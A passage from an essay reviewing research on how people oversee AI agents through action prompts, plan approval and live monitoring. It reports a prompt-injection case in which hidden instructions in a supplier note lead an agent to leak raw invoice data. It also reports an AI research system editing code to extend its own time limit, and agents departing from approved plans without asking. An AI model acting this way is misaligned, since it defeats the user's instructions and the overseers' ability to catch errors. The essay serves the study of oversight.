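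More automation generally meant better performance when the automation worked, with an average correlation of 0.51, but worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, with an average correlation of −0.34. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The evidence on situation awareness was weaker, with an average correlation of −0.29. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found that it fell as automation increased, four found no effect and two found that it rose. One of those two was Endsley's own later experiment on a dynamic control task, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999).

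Some of the evidence for lower awareness was also indirect. Onnasch and her colleagues inferred poor awareness when people followed the automation's wrong advice or missed a fault that it had missed. That may be a fair inference, but it would be circular to then use low awareness to explain the same errors. Critics objected to this kind of reasoning in research on complacency.

The result that matters more for action prompts comes from six of the experiments, which compared automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also selects an action. In these, performance after a breakdown fell as the degree of automation rose, with an average correlation of −0.90. The researchers looked for this boundary only after seeing the main results, and they had only six experiments to go on, so the figure is more a reason for further research than an estimate. An agent that asks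 permission to run `rm -r exports/2023` is automation of the second kind, because it has already selected the action. The user can refuse but hasn't had to work out what to do, and Onnasch and her colleagues think that choosing the action is what keeps people aware of the situation. They compare this to a finding in memory research that people remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read.

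Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study the control of nuclear power plants, doubt that any of this applies to skilled work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only 4 of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and that one of those 4 gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. On their own, these four experiments show hardly any consistent effect.

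*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. They used a computerised procedure system at four levels of automation, the lowest of which was manual work. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, but the predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

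The meta-analysts and a colleague replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues). They object that the study didn't test a failure of the automation, because a valve in the plant would not close but the procedure system kept working. A system that helps people manage faults, and doesn't itself fail, may well help more when it does more. They also object to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important at the time. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

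Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. For action prompts, though, the objection about the valve is hard to answer, because an experiment in which the aid never erred can't show whether people catch an agent's own errors. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that students with a few hours' training don't represent professionals well, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex work. Someone who approves a series of commands will probably understand the job less well than someone who typed them. These experiments don't show how much less, or whether an experienced programmer would lose as much understanding as a student does.

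### What a single prompt leaves out

The pilots, students and plant crews in this research had displays of the process they were supervising. Someone approving an agent's actions one at a time may have much less information. Hossain and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unsafe request. A local violation is evident from the details of the proposed action, such as a payment to a recipient whom the user has ruled out. A cumulative violation can be recognized only by relating the action to earlier steps.

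In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent may send email, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file would break the user's instruction because of the raw rows added several steps earlier, but nothing in the request shows that they are there.

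A test without human reviewers shows how much detecting violations depends on knowing the earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues built a program that records an agent's actions and tracks which files came from which sources. It detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when the researchers removed its record of earlier events, and 30 when they instead removed the comparison with the user's instructions. The 80 cases were variations on only 16 scenarios, so the exact figures may not carry over to other work. Still, the program missed four-fifths of the violations without the history, and tiredness or boredom can't explain that. A person who gets the same request without having followed the earlier steps has no better basis for a decision.

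A complete history of the agent's actions can supply some facts missing from the prompt, but it would not reveal the danger of the deletion on the file server, because the Sunday job is not one of those actions. A reviewer could read every entry, confirm that the copy matched the originals and approve the deletion with good reason.

### Four versions of the same prompt

Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval interfaces to test whether people would use the missing context if they had it. Together, the volunteers made 960 decisions about email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, some of them at the end of a 12-step sequence.

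The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. The next version added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The chronological log added the user's original instructions and an ordered list of everything the agent had done. The linked summary contained the same facts as the log but grouped the relevant ones. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor, and it highlighted the two events that established this. The summary did not label the request a violation, so the volunteers still had to compare the request with the instructions.

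The last two columns of the table give *d′* and the threshold. A higher *d′* means people distinguish unsafe requests from harmless ones more reliably, and a lower threshold means they refuse more readily.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | *d′* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 1.38 |
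| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 1.15 |
| Linked summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 1.07 |

With each step down the table, people became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones and somewhat readier to refuse. The change in their threshold for refusing explains less than half of the improvement. If people with the linked summary had kept their lower threshold but told requests apart only as well as people with the conventional prompt, they would have approved about 43% of the unsafe requests instead of 24%. These estimates are rough. Even if all the decisions were independent, the rise in *d′* from 1.26 to 1.77 would be slightly less than twice its standard error.

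Most of the fall in unsafe approvals, 22.5 percentage points, came between the conventional prompt and the log, which contain different facts. Many of the mistakes with the conventional prompt therefore came from missing facts. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the rarity of unsafe requests is unlikely to explain the mistakes.

A real user might do better with the conventional prompt than these volunteers did. Neither that prompt nor the version with exact details included the user's instructions, but someone who had told an agent to send only totals could remember that instruction. They might also have noticed an earlier step that looked wrong.

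But people with the log still approved about a third of the unsafe requests. These mistakes are closer to those described in the research on awareness, because people had all the facts they needed but failed to read them, connect them or see what they meant. Complacency might explain some of these mistakes, but testing that would require recording which log entries people opened, as the life-support experiments did with the plant's readings. The linked summary makes such a test easier because it identifies the events that settle each case, which gives a standard for how much checking is enough. Hossain and colleagues report how long people took but not what they looked at.

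It is unclear whether the linked summary is better than the log. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the summary, but the 95% credible interval, the range of plausible values under the statistical model, runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The summary might help with cumulative and local violations. People approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations with the summary and 29 of 80 with the log, and 7 of 40 local violations with the summary and 10 of 40 with the log. When a violation depended on a connection running through several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either interface, possibly because one sentence is too short to explain how a file was derived through a series of other files.

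Summaries also create a new risk, because people may trust one that is wrong. The summaries in this experiment were correct, but the program behind them missed some violations in its own test. A user who relied on a wrong summary and never opened the events behind it would be showing automation bias, and quite possibly complacency. Hossain and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest testing people with deliberately wrong summaries.

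The study's other limits are ordinary for a first study. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through social media, had only 20 for each interface, and don't say that they assigned them at random. They did not register their analyses in advance and describe them as exploratory. The sessions were also short. Reading the extra context takes work, and the longer people have to do it, the less likely they are to read every entry. On a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, people rated their workload at 27 with the conventional prompt and 44 with the log. At the median times in the table, answering 50 prompts would take about 14 minutes with the conventional prompt and 32 with the log.

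### Following the agent's path

Watching an agent work gives a person much more information than isolated prompts do, but the agent still influences what they pay attention to. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using web agents, which operate websites by clicking and typing. The websites contained dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they might not want, such as a box already ticked to share personal data.

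Twenty-two people each did 16 tasks, such as buying a product or subscribing to a channel, on websites with one dark pattern each. They did eight tasks by themselves. In the other eight, they oversaw OpenAI's web agent Operator by watching a recording of it at work, with its written plan beside the web page. They could pause the recording. Letting it continue counted as approval, and skipping the rest as refusal. This setup is mostly live monitoring, with something like an action prompt when the agent stopped for user input.

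When asked after each task whether they had noticed anything manipulative, people said "no" 66% of the time when overseeing the agent and 59% when working alone. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrated on the path the agent took and paid less attention to the rest of the page. But with 176 tasks in each condition, a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

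The interviews are better evidence that attention narrowed. Four people admitted that they had looked only at the item the agent selected and had missed manipulative claims about other products. One said the agent had clicked on a product and "I did not even see other ones". Thirteen had to guess why the agent made its choices. Eight said they switched between the plan and the web page and often missed actions while doing so.

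In most of these cases the information was on the screen, so people lost awareness of something they could have seen. But two other people missed alternatives in browser tabs the agent had not opened, and they couldn't open those tabs themselves because they were watching a recording. Someone overseeing a live agent could open them, but would have to think of it, and the agent might have moved on by then.

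Noticing less did not generally lead to worse results. Tang and colleagues write that in 14 of the 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the dark pattern when overseeing the agent, but their table shows an improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a decline in 2. People often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided a dark pattern without recognising it.

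Some of the improvement probably came from Operator rather than its overseers. In an earlier test without human oversight, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other 5. In those 11 tasks, at least 90% of the overseers avoided the dark pattern. In the other 5, the share ranged from 25% to 82%, with about 11 people in each task.

When the agent explicitly asked people to confirm an action, they almost always examined it, so a prompt can get them to look. People overseeing the agent also did better than people working alone in four of the five tasks. But when a website disguised a relevant piece of information, only a third of the overseers took it into account. Examining the action was not enough, because the deciding fact was elsewhere on the page.

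## What does judging a plan demand that watching a process does not?

Watching a process is deviation detection. The observer has an expected course in mind, checks the actual course from time to time, and responds when the two differ by too much. In the flight simulation, for example, a displaced pointer meant a malfunction.

deviation = observed value − expected value

If a tank should hold 2,000 litres, give or take 100, and the gauge reads 1,700, the reading is 300 litres too low and the operator has to find out why. The operator might miss this by not looking at the gauge, by expecting the wrong level, or by accepting too large a difference. Complacency mainly concerns the first of these mistakes.

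Someone judging a plan has no observed value to compare with the result they want, because nothing has happened yet. They have to predict the result by working out how each step changes the situation for the next one. They also have to supply conditions the plan leaves unstated, such as the archive having room for the copies, and notice missing steps. Nothing on the page shows a missing step the way a displaced pointer on a gauge shows a deviation.

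### How fire commanders test a plan

Fire commanders interviewed by the psychologist Gary Klein about difficult decisions insisted that they hardly ever compared options. He had expected to hear that experience let them compare fewer, perhaps just two. Klein (1993) explains their method with his recognition-primed decision model in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, a report for people who design military and other systems.

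In this model, an experienced commander first recognises what kind of situation it is, and so knows which goals are sensible, which signs matter, what to expect next and what people usually do. In a simple case, they then act. If the stakes are high or the case is complicated, they first use mental simulation: they imagine carrying out the action step by step in this particular building and look for problems. If they find one, they change the action to avoid it, or drop it and consider another.

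One of Klein's cases took place in the Persian Gulf in 1988. An American cruiser was escorting its unarmed flagship when two Iranian fighters began circling closer. An obvious defence against a missile is to fire chaff, a cloud of material that draws the missile off course. The cruiser's electronic warfare officer imagined doing this and rejected the idea, because the cruiser was between the fighters and the flagship, and a missile that missed the cruiser might hit the flagship instead.

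The words "fire chaff" don't mention the flagship. The officer found the flaw by combining the action with what they already knew about where the ships and aircraft were. An administrator who reads "copy the exports to the archive folder" would need similar knowledge about the archive.

People who think of an action because they recognise the situation usually have some idea of its weaknesses from earlier cases. Klein warns that this background is likely to be missing when the option comes from somebody else or from a decision support system, and that carrying out the option can be risky. He was writing about the decision aids of the early 1990s, but someone reviewing an AI agent's plan also lacks that background.

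Klein also describes a review of about 450 decisions by firefighters, airline pilots and intensive care nurses. They admitted to 25 wrong choices, and lack of experience could account for 21 of them. In one case, a fairly new fire commander inspected a burning building and judged the fire controllable. He didn't realise the building had balloon construction, a type of frame that becomes unstable if even a small fire damages its supports. The roof soon became unstable.

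This commander had looked at the building, but he didn't know that the type of frame mattered. Looking longer would have helped only if he had known what to look for, so complacency explains the mistake poorly. The count of 21 is less certain than it seems, because people may find it easier to admit to inexperience than to carelessness, and they can report only the mistakes they recognise. The people who reported these mistakes were also choosing their own actions rather than approving an agent's plan.

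### How much can people imagine?

Klein, in *Sources of Power*, reports that the mental simulations he studied were not very elaborate, which he attributes to limited working memory. He and his colleague Beth Crandall estimated that people typically handle no more than three moving parts and six steps in a simulation, according to a passage of the book quoted on the reading service Bookmate. This estimate comes from studying how people describe real decisions, so it is better read as what they usually manage than as a fixed limit.

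The Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025) describes experiments that more directly compare imagining with watching. Psychologists Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman showed online participants an animation of one or two bouncing balls, which then vanished. People predicted fairly well when a single invisible ball would hit the ground, but did badly with two. They did slightly better when the two balls had been moving in tandem, and much better when both stayed visible until they landed.

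Balaban and Ullman also offered people a good deal of money for getting it right, but the money didn't seem to make a difference. It should have helped if people could follow the second ball by trying harder. So some failures of imagination probably don't come from a lack of effort, and telling people to be more careful wouldn't prevent them. But judging a plan is easier than this task in one way, because the reviewer can stop after each step, whereas an imaginary ball has to keep moving.

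People also have ways around the limit. Klein mentions treating several steps as one unit, writing things down and drawing diagrams. In *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning*, Hegarty reviews studies in which people look at a still diagram of a machine and work out how its parts would move. They can solve complex problems within the limits of working memory by breaking each problem into smaller ones.

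With a written plan, the reviewer doesn't have to remember the steps. The plan usually doesn't record the situation after each step, but the reviewer can add that. In the file server example, the administrator could write down where the customer data is at the start and after each step. It is in one place at the start, in two places after the copy, and only in the archive after the deletion.

That plan has six steps and roughly three moving parts: the originals, the copies and the free space. This is within Klein's estimate, so the administrator can probably imagine the whole plan without much trouble. The Sunday job would be a fourth part, but the administrator leaves it out because they don't know it belongs there, not because they lack room for it in working memory.

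### Imagining that the plan works

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people often use a "simulation heuristic", judging how likely an outcome is by how easily they can imagine the situation leading to it. This can mislead someone reviewing a plan, because the plan describes in detail how it would succeed, but the reviewer has to imagine any way it could fail.

A plan made of likely steps can seem more likely to work than it is. If each of six steps has a 95% chance of working, and the steps are independent, all six will work about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). A reviewer who finds every step easy to imagine may not notice how the small chances of failure add up.

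Imagining something can also make people more confident that it is true. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review by the psychologist Derek Koehler, found this effect in studies that asked people to explain a possibility or imagine a scenario. Edward Hirt and a co-author later summarised the same research and added that merely naming a future event for people to think about can make it seem more likely.

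Koehler's explanation is that people temporarily assume the possibility is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, how they weigh evidence and what information they look for, and they pay less attention to other possibilities. If the administrator assumes that the exports will be safe in the archive, the obvious checks are whether the copy finished and whether it matches the originals. If they assume instead that the exports have disappeared by Monday, the obvious question is what could have removed them.

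If Koehler is right, imagining that a plan fails should make people more confident that it will fail. Klein uses this effect in an exercise he calls a premortem, in which planners imagine that their plan has already failed. He reports that the exercise seems to reduce their confidence in the plan. *The Role of Mental Simulation in Judgments of Likelihood* (Dougherty, Gettys and Thomas, 1997) found that how likely a scenario seems also depends partly on whether people come up with one scenario or several.

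A reviewer who imagines a sound plan working should become more confident in it, so greater confidence is not necessarily a mistake. These studies would show that plan reviewers are overconfident only if their confidence rose more than the quality of the plans justified. A reviewer can also avoid the effect by approving a plan without imagining anything, but that is hardly a better review.

In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross compared when people predicted they would finish their own academic and everyday tasks with when they actually finished. The predictions were too optimistic. When people thought aloud, they mostly described how the work ahead would go and paid little attention to earlier tasks that had run late. The optimism disappeared when the researchers had them connect their past experience with the prediction.

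However, people who predicted when somebody else would finish tended to overestimate the time. Someone who reviews an agent's plan resembles these observers, because the agent wrote the plan and will do the work. But the reviewer also set the goal and wants the job done, which makes them more like the people who were too optimistic about their own finish times. The study doesn't show which similarity matters more, and finishing an essay late is a different kind of problem from losing customer files. The study gives a reason to test whether plan reviewers are overconfident, but not to assume that they are.

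### What would reveal the Sunday job?

The administrator won't discover the Sunday job by rereading the plan for the file server, because the plan covers only what the agent will do. The table shows what the administrator could notice with different kinds of knowledge.

| What the administrator knows | What they could notice |
|---|---|
| Only what is in the plan | The copy and the check come before the deletion |
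| The archive will hold the only copy after step 5 | The customer data now depends on the archive |
| Some archive folders delete files automatically | The plan has no step for finding out how long this one keeps files |
| This archive is emptied every Sunday | The exports will be gone on Monday |

The knowledge in the third row is enough to prevent the loss. Even without knowing about Sunday, an administrator who knows that archives sometimes delete files has reason to ask the agent to look at the server's scheduled jobs before it starts. In Klein's terms, this knowledge comes from experience of similar cases.

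Now suppose the administrator watches the agent live and compares its actions with the plan. Every step matches the plan, so watching more closely wouldn't help.

The deviation appears on Sunday, when the archive becomes empty, days after the agent finished its work. An administrator would notice it immediately only if they were watching the archive at that moment, and even then it would be too late to save the files.

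Live monitoring could help by showing the administrator a fact that wasn't in the plan. While looking for large folders, the agent might list the scheduled jobs, and the line about Sunday might appear on the screen. But that line describes a job that is working normally, so there is no deviation to notice. The administrator would have to recognize the danger by imagining what the job will do to the copies, and then stop the agent before it deletes the originals.

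### Monitors also imagine, and agents change their plans

Skilled monitors do this kind of thinking all the time. The commander of the cruiser in the Persian Gulf watched two aircraft and tried to imagine them preparing to attack. He couldn't see why an attacker would fly around in plain view with his radars on, and harassment fitted their behaviour much better. He held his fire, but told his crew to watch for signs that he was wrong, such as a fighter suddenly turning away, as it might after launching a missile. The crew knew what to expect because of mental simulation, and would have relied on deviation detection to find out if the commander was mistaken.

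A monitor who expects the wrong thing can misread a deviation. In a flight simulator study that Klein describes, the oil pressure in one engine dropped, and the flight engineer reduced power. This reduced the flow of fuel, which helps cool the engine, so the temperature rose. The engineer had learned about this link in training but had forgotten it, so he took the higher temperature for another sign of damage and shut the engine down. He was paying attention, since he noticed the deviation straight away, but he didn't understand that he had caused it.

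Judging a plan doesn't always require mental simulation, either. *Projecting the Future for Situation Assessment and Planning* (Hayes-Roth, 1980) distinguishes three ways of predicting what will happen: remembering a similar case, analysing the problem formally, and simulating it mentally. An administrator who lost files in the same archive last year would remember the Sunday job without simulating the plan.

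Both kinds of review can involve imagination, since a monitor's situation awareness includes anticipating what comes next. But a monitor also sees some of what is actually happening and can use it to correct a wrong idea. A plan reviewer has only the plan and what they know or look up, so a wrong idea about the archive can go uncorrected until the agent has finished.

Approving a plan also doesn't mean that the agent will follow it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes gaps between the user's goal, the agent's plan and what the agent does. Agents revise their plans as they run into errors or missing information. One of the primer's examples is the AI Scientist, a research automation system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When some of its experiments exceeded a time limit during testing, the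 system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster.

A person could have approved a good plan for those experiments and still needed to notice this change. The approved plan makes the change easier to detect because the monitor knows what should happen. Suppose the archive runs out of space halfway through the copy on the file server. The agent compresses the remaining files, skips the check because the compressed files no longer match the originals byte for byte, and moves on to the deletion. The reviewer couldn't have seen this in the plan, but a monitor who remembers that a check should come before the deletion can notice that it hasn't happened.

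Noticing that something hasn't happened takes skill. Klein writes in *Sources of Power* that the absence of a key event surprises experts but not novices, who have less idea of what to expect. The plan could partly make up for a monitor's inexperience by listing which events should happen, and in what order.

Imagining the plan beforehand could also make the monitor worse at this. Klein notes that once people have built a mental simulation, they become attached to it. They keep explaining away contrary evidence and lose track of how much they have dismissed. An administrator who has imagined the copy going smoothly might see the compression as a sensible shortcut and the missing check as a delay in the display. Klein was describing people diagnosing what was going on, so it is an open question whether approving an agent's plan has the same effect.

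Some developers treat planning and monitoring as separate jobs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of software agents. They found developers setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning with it, monitoring it as it worked and reviewing its work afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so other users may divide the work differently.

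### Prose plans and computed previews

A program can work out some of what a reviewer would otherwise have to imagine. A prose plan describes what the agent intends to do, while a computed preview lists the changes a particular command would make, which a program calculates from the current state of the files without changing them. For example, the file-copying program rsync has a "dry run" option that shows which files it would copy or delete.

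Suppose step 5 of the plan reads "delete the originals". A preview might list 2,314 files in `exports/2023`, including 38 that somebody changed this week. The administrator no longer has to imagine what "the originals" covers, and can see that some of the files may still be in use. They can compare the list with what they expected, so judging this step becomes more like deviation detection. The comparison also happens before anything has changed.

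The agent can't always produce such a preview when it presents its plan. Nobody can list the files for step 5 until the agent has found the old exports in step 2. A list that the agent guesses in advance is still a prose plan, even if it looks like a preview. A real preview may be available only just before the deletion, when the administrator would see it in an action prompt. It can also go out of date if somebody changes the files before the agent runs the command.

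A preview of the deletion wouldn't reveal the Sunday job, because a preview shows only what that one command does. The administrator could find the problem by running the whole plan on a copy of the server and setting the copy's clock forward to Monday. They would then see the empty archive without having to predict it. But the test would work only if the copy included the scheduled jobs and ran past Sunday, so somebody would first have to realise that judging the plan includes considering what happens after the agent finishes.

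## How well do people judge plans that a machine proposes?

In 1994, Layton, Smith and McCoy tested three versions of a computer tool that helped airline pilots change course around bad weather. With the simplest version, pilots sketched a route and the computer worked out consequences such as fuel use. The second version could also search for a route within limits the pilot had set. The third proposed a route by itself. In one scenario, the third version proposed a poor route, and pilots using that version chose the route more often than pilots who had only the sketching tool.

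The pilots who got an automatic proposal could still sketch their own routes and compare them with it. Their choices alone don't show whether they skipped that comparison or whether the proposal influenced it. Koehler's account of imagination suggests how a proposal could influence the comparison, since someone who starts by assuming that a route is good will mostly look for evidence that it works.

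### Route changes for a convoy

The two convoy experiments for the US Army also used proposed routes, and Wright and colleagues counted it as complacent behaviour each time a participant accepted a wrong one. Each experiment had 60 participants with an average age of 21, recruited through a university. They led the convoy through three missions of about half an hour each, in which RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, 6 of them wrong. Each suggestion covered only the next stretch of road, so it was a very small plan, larger than an action prompt but smaller than the plans that AI agents present.

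To spot a wrong suggestion, participants had to use messages from their commander. For example, RoboLeader might recommend a detour because the map showed a possible bomb ahead, even though the commander had already reported that the road was clear. All participants received the information they needed to choose correctly, and once they acknowledged a suggestion, the simulation paused until they decided.

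In each experiment, a third of the participants got only the suggestion. Another third also got RoboLeader's reason for it, such as a potential explosive device. The rest got the reason and the age of the report behind it. In the second experiment, the map showed hazards on the suggested route as well as the current one, and RoboLeader's reasons covered both routes.

The table gives the average number of mistakes per person, with *d′* (higher means better discrimination) and the threshold (lower means more willing to refuse) calculated from them.

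| | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Good suggestions refused (of 12) | *d′* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no reason | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| First, reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| First, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Second experiment, no reason | 1.00 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Second, reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Second, reason and age of report | 1.50 | 3.10 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

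In the first experiment, giving people a reason cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds and hardly increased wrong refusals, so they became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Adding the age of the report undid most of this improvement. A participant who learned that a report was four hours old still had to guess whether that made it unreliable.

When given no reasons for the suggestions, people in the second experiment accepted one wrong suggestion on average, compared with more than three in the first. They also refused over four times as many good suggestions. Their *d′* was about the same, and they got slightly fewer of the 18 decisions right (13.2 compared with 14.1), so they were mainly readier to refuse, perhaps because they could now see hazards on the detour too. The *d′* values are rough, since they pool people with very different habits, and the two experiments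 had different participants. Still, counting only wrong acceptances can make people look less complacent when they are just refusing more suggestions, good and bad.

Individual results also varied widely around the averages. In the first experiment, 6 of the 20 people who got no reasons accepted all six wrong suggestions, and only 2 accepted none. Someone who accepts every wrong suggestion probably either isn't comparing them with the commander's messages or has decided to follow RoboLeader regardless, so complacency is a plausible description of these six. The group that got a reason but not the age of the report did best and also reported the least trust in RoboLeader, which fits the idea that trust discourages checking.

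However, RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, and participants knew it wasn't completely reliable. In the flight simulation, people became complacent with automation whose failures they seldom noticed. An AI agent that nearly always proposes sound plans might produce more complacency than RoboLeader did.

### Six everyday plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested how people judge an AI agent's plans. They recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, after excluding the others for reasons such as failed attention checks. Each person had six tasks in a simulated environment: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. For each task, the agent wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was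 already an old model when the study appeared, so its error rates are no guide to current agents, though people's responses to a tidy, plausible plan may have changed less.

About half the participants could edit the plans by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps, while the others had to use them unchanged. In each group, some people then approved or changed every action as the agent carried out the plan, while the agent ran by itself for the rest. The experiment therefore covers both plan approval and something close to action prompts.

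Because 63 of the people could not affect the plans or the results, their answers are the simplest test of judgement. They said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

| Task | Fault in the plan | Trusted the plan | Outcome was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Two transactions in a step that allows one action | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card | No step for finding the full card number | 79% | 78% |
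| Television repair | A final step that the agent has no tool for | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | None | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | None | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

People trusted all six plans about equally, although the success rates ranged from 0% to 98%. They trusted the currency plan, which failed every time, more than the flight plan, which almost always worked.

He and colleagues scored this trust against their own ratings of the plans rather than against the outcomes. They therefore counted trust in the credit card plan as mistaken, even though the plan worked in most cases, and trust in the trip plan as correct, even though that plan nearly always failed. But the choice of standard hardly affects the conclusion. Among all the people who couldn't edit, about 13% distrusted the flawed plans and about 13% distrusted the sound ones. These rates give a *d′* of roughly zero,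 which is no evidence that people could tell flawed plans from sound ones.

The three tasks with flawed plans were also the three that people in a pilot study had found riskiest, which makes it impossible to separate the effects of risk and plan quality. But the higher risk should have made the flawed plans easier to distrust. Two of them involved letting an agent handle money, and someone nervous about that would have doubted both plans without finding any fault in them.

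The faults were not obvious from the text. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and also to sell dollars, and the plan listed both transactions in detail under one main step. The agent could perform only one action for each main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A person reading the plan as ordinary English would find nothing missing. To see the fault, they had to apply the rule that each main step allowed only one action.

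The repair plan ended with a step for notifying the user of the reservation number. The agent had no tool for this, and in the researchers' example run it submitted the repair request a second time instead. The plan would have made sense for a person booking a repair, so here, too, readers could spot the problem only if they knew what the agent could do.

### What happened when people edited the plans

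Editing helped a little with the currency plan. The fix was to split one step into two, and the people who could edit had learned the rule about main steps in a tutorial, but only about 12% of them completed both transactions. Everyone who had to use the original plan failed, including those who approved each action. They might have noticed that the second transaction was missing, but by then they could not add a step, so their failure is not evidence that they overlooked anything.

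Editing made the results worse in the alarm task. The agent's plan was already correct, and the result was right about 92% of the time when people couldn't edit the plan, but only about 79% when they could. The flight and trip plans also got slightly worse. On a five-point scale, the average rating for all six plans was 3.8 without editing and between 3.6 and 3.7 with it. The harm may have been slightly greater than these figures show, because He and colleagues excluded four participants as outliers for producing more than three poor plans each.

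Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Together they used the buttons for adding, deleting and splitting steps 703 times, nearly once per plan, and more than half of these changes were deletions. One participant, who was not typical, found the planning "really challenging" and mostly kept the original plans because they looked fine.

The people who could edit the plans reported less confidence in them and found planning more mentally demanding and frustrating. But their trust matched the quality of the plans in only about half of the cases, the same as for people who couldn't edit, so editing didn't help them tell which plans to doubt.

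He and colleagues had expected editing plans to make people more critical, much as debugging a program does. But a programmer usually starts debugging from a symptom, such as a crash or a wrong total. The participants who edited plans had only the text, and they saw no results from running the plan until it was too late to change it. The participant who had mostly kept the original plans suggested planning, testing, observing the result and then returning to planning. Claude Code's plan mode allows part of this, since the agent can explore the files before it writes a plan.

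### A good plan that the agent didn't follow

Under the plan for the trip to Japan, the agent would show the user several itineraries and ask them to choose one. When the agent ran by itself, it usually chose an itinerary without asking, and its choice didn't match the request. It then booked hotels for that itinerary. Someone who had approved the plan would have had good reason to expect to be asked.

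When people had to approve each action, they could correct this, and the share of correct results rose from about 5% to about 23%. Most people still ended up with a wrong result, although they could compare the itinerary with the request. This evidence concerns approving actions rather than plans, but it suggests that people who start with a sound plan can still miss a departure from it, even when the agent stops and asks.

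The trip was an extreme case of a problem seen across the experiment. Of the 717 final plans with the highest rating, 235 still led to a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as the itinerary. In nearly all the rest, it failed to produce a valid action at some step.

Experienced developers nevertheless sometimes treat a plan as the "faithful proxy" that Mitchell and colleagues describe, and assume the agent will follow it. This shortcut saves them from reading every action, and it is reasonable if the agent rarely departs from its plans. It would have been unreasonable with the GPT-3.5 agent. Researchers would have to measure how often current agents depart from approved plans in ways that matter, for each agent and type of work.

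The 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues knew far more about agents than an ordinary user does. Twelve used them for work every day, and thirteen had programmed for at least seven years. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and took shortcuts such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Such shortcuts, like trust in a plan, replace a long check with a short one. Whether they are complacent depends on how many faults the short check misses and how many a longer one would have caught, which interviews can't measure.

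The interviews do suggest an important difference from the experiments. In what Dhanorkar and colleagues call co-planning, the developer helps make the plan before the agent starts work, instead of only judging a finished one. Helping to decide the steps requires the developer to think about what the job involves. The pilots who sketched their own routes had to do the same, and they were less likely to end up with the computer's poor route. It would be worth testing whether developers also find more faults in plans they have helped to write, since they might instead become attached to them.

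### What does a 39% refusal rate mean?

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of action prompts. Anthropic infers that users examine plans more critically, which may well be true, but people can reject a proposal for several reasons.

The administrator with the full file server might refuse the plan because they remember the Sunday job that empties the archive. They might also refuse because they changed their mind after seeing the plan and would rather buy more storage, or because they want the plan revised so that the agent lists the old exports before it copies anything. Only in the first case have they caught an error in the plan. Anthropic doesn't break the 39% down by reason.

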